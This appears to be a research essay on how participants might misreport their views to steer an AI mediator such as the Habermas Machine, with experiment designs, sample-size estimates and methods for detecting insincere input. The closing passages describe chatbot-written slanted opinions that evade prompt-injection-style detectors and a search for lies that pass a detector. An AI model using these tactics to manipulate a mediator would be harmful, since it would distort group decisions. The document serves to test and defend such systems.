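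The researchers studied facilitation, not whether participants lied. They told participants that groups whose members agreed more would have more influence on the final donations. This gave participants a reason to agree, so their final choices may not show what they really wanted. Suppose one member wants to give 60 per cent to a charity and the other two want to give 30. If he says 60, the group's average is 40. If he says 30, the average falls to 30, but the group has more influence on the donations.

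If agreement doubles a group's weight from 1 to 2, a member may be able to help a charity by claiming to want less for it than he does. Suppose the other groups, with a combined weight of 10, give the charity 10 per cent on average. The member's honest answer leads to an overall share of 12.7 per cent, while the false one, which brings his group into agreement, leads to 13.3 per cent. A test of manipulation would have to drop this bonus for agreement.

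The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but they affected how much some charities received. One facilitation style reduced the share given to a women's rights charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with unaided discussion. The transcripts suggested the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals when summarising, which may have made those proposals seem more important. If so, a participant could gain influence by opening with an extreme proposal. A future experiment could test this tactic directly.

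A new experiment could adapt the task by first asking each member to state privately how he would divide the donation. The experimenter promises that in one group out of ten, a randomly chosen member's private answer will decide the division. This is random dictatorship, so honesty is the best strategy. In the other groups, the members write opinions and the mediator drafts a statement that specifies a division, which the experimenter pays out. If a member privately wants to give one charity 60 per cent, and the statement gives it 40 when he is honest and 48 when he lies, lying gains him eight points. The experimenter needs no reward model to judge the result, as long as the member only wants the division to be as close as possible to his private answer.

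To measure the gain from manipulation, the experimenter should randomly assign who attempts it, since people who choose to lie may differ from those who don't. The experimenter would tell some members to write sincerely, and would explain to the others how the mediator works and let them write whatever serves their aim. Further sessions with the same people would show whether they improve with practice. The experimenter should also compare the statements with the private answers rather than rely on participants' impressions. In the charity experiments, participants often said that the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before.

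Such an experiment should recruit extra groups because some people will leave early. The formula that Parisi and colleagues used gives a requirement of 86 and 264 groups for their two experiments, and they recruited enough people for both. They then excluded any group that lost a member, which left only 68 and 225 groups. At those rates, a test that needs 283 complete groups should recruit between about 335 and 360, and more if the groups have five members.

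### Detecting insincere input

An organiser may want to detect misreports as well as measure what they gain. The Habermas Machine collects a rating, a written opinion and a ranking of drafts from each participant, so the organiser can check whether the three are consistent. If someone rates himself as mildly in favour of compulsory voting, writes an opinion demanding heavy fines, and then ranks a moderate draft first, the opinion looks exaggerated. The organiser can also compare the ranking that the reward model predicts from an opinion with the one the participant later submits.

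Honest people can look inconsistent too. They may write ironically or unclearly, the reward model may misread them, or they may change their minds after reading the drafts. In the Habermas Machine study, the correlation between a text's estimated position and its author's own rating was only 0.64, so many sincere participants would show a gap between the two.

Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest participants. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants lie, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of liars and 10 per cent of honest people. It then flags 40 liars and 95 honest participants, so about seven in ten of the people it flags are honest. People who write in non-standard English would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others. Giving flagged opinions less weight would often penalise people whom the mediator had misunderstood. It would be safer to ask flagged participants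 whether the mediator has understood their view, although a liar could say yes.

Liars who know about the check can also adapt to it. A liar can make his rating match his false opinion without affecting the group statement, but making his ranking match is riskier. If he demanded heavy fines in order to get a moderate statement, he has to rank the heavy-fines draft above the moderate one to pass the check, and the heavy-fines draft might win. The check therefore discourages some lies, because liars have to vote as if their false opinions were real. But it also discourages honest participants from changing their minds, since a new position could look like evidence of lying.

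Chatbots make adaptation easier because they can write an opinion, a critique and a ranking that all fit the same false view. A slanted opinion also doesn't contain the instructions to the model that help detectors recognise prompt injections, and every sentence in it may be true.

An organiser can learn how common exaggeration is, without accusing anyone, by telling a random half of the participants that the mediator will use their opinions and the other half, truthfully, that it will not. If the first half write more extreme opinions on average, the difference is probably due to strategy, although people may also write with less care when nothing depends on it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 393 people in each half. This test applies the third criterion of honesty (whether a person would have written the same text if it had no effect) to a population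 instead of an individual.

If the organiser uses a detector, the tester should treat it as part of the mediator and repeat the search for the best lie with the detector on. A lie that worked before may now fail, but the search may find another that passes the detector and gains almost as much. The tester should also run the honest paraphrases through the detector to see how often it penalises people for their choice of words.
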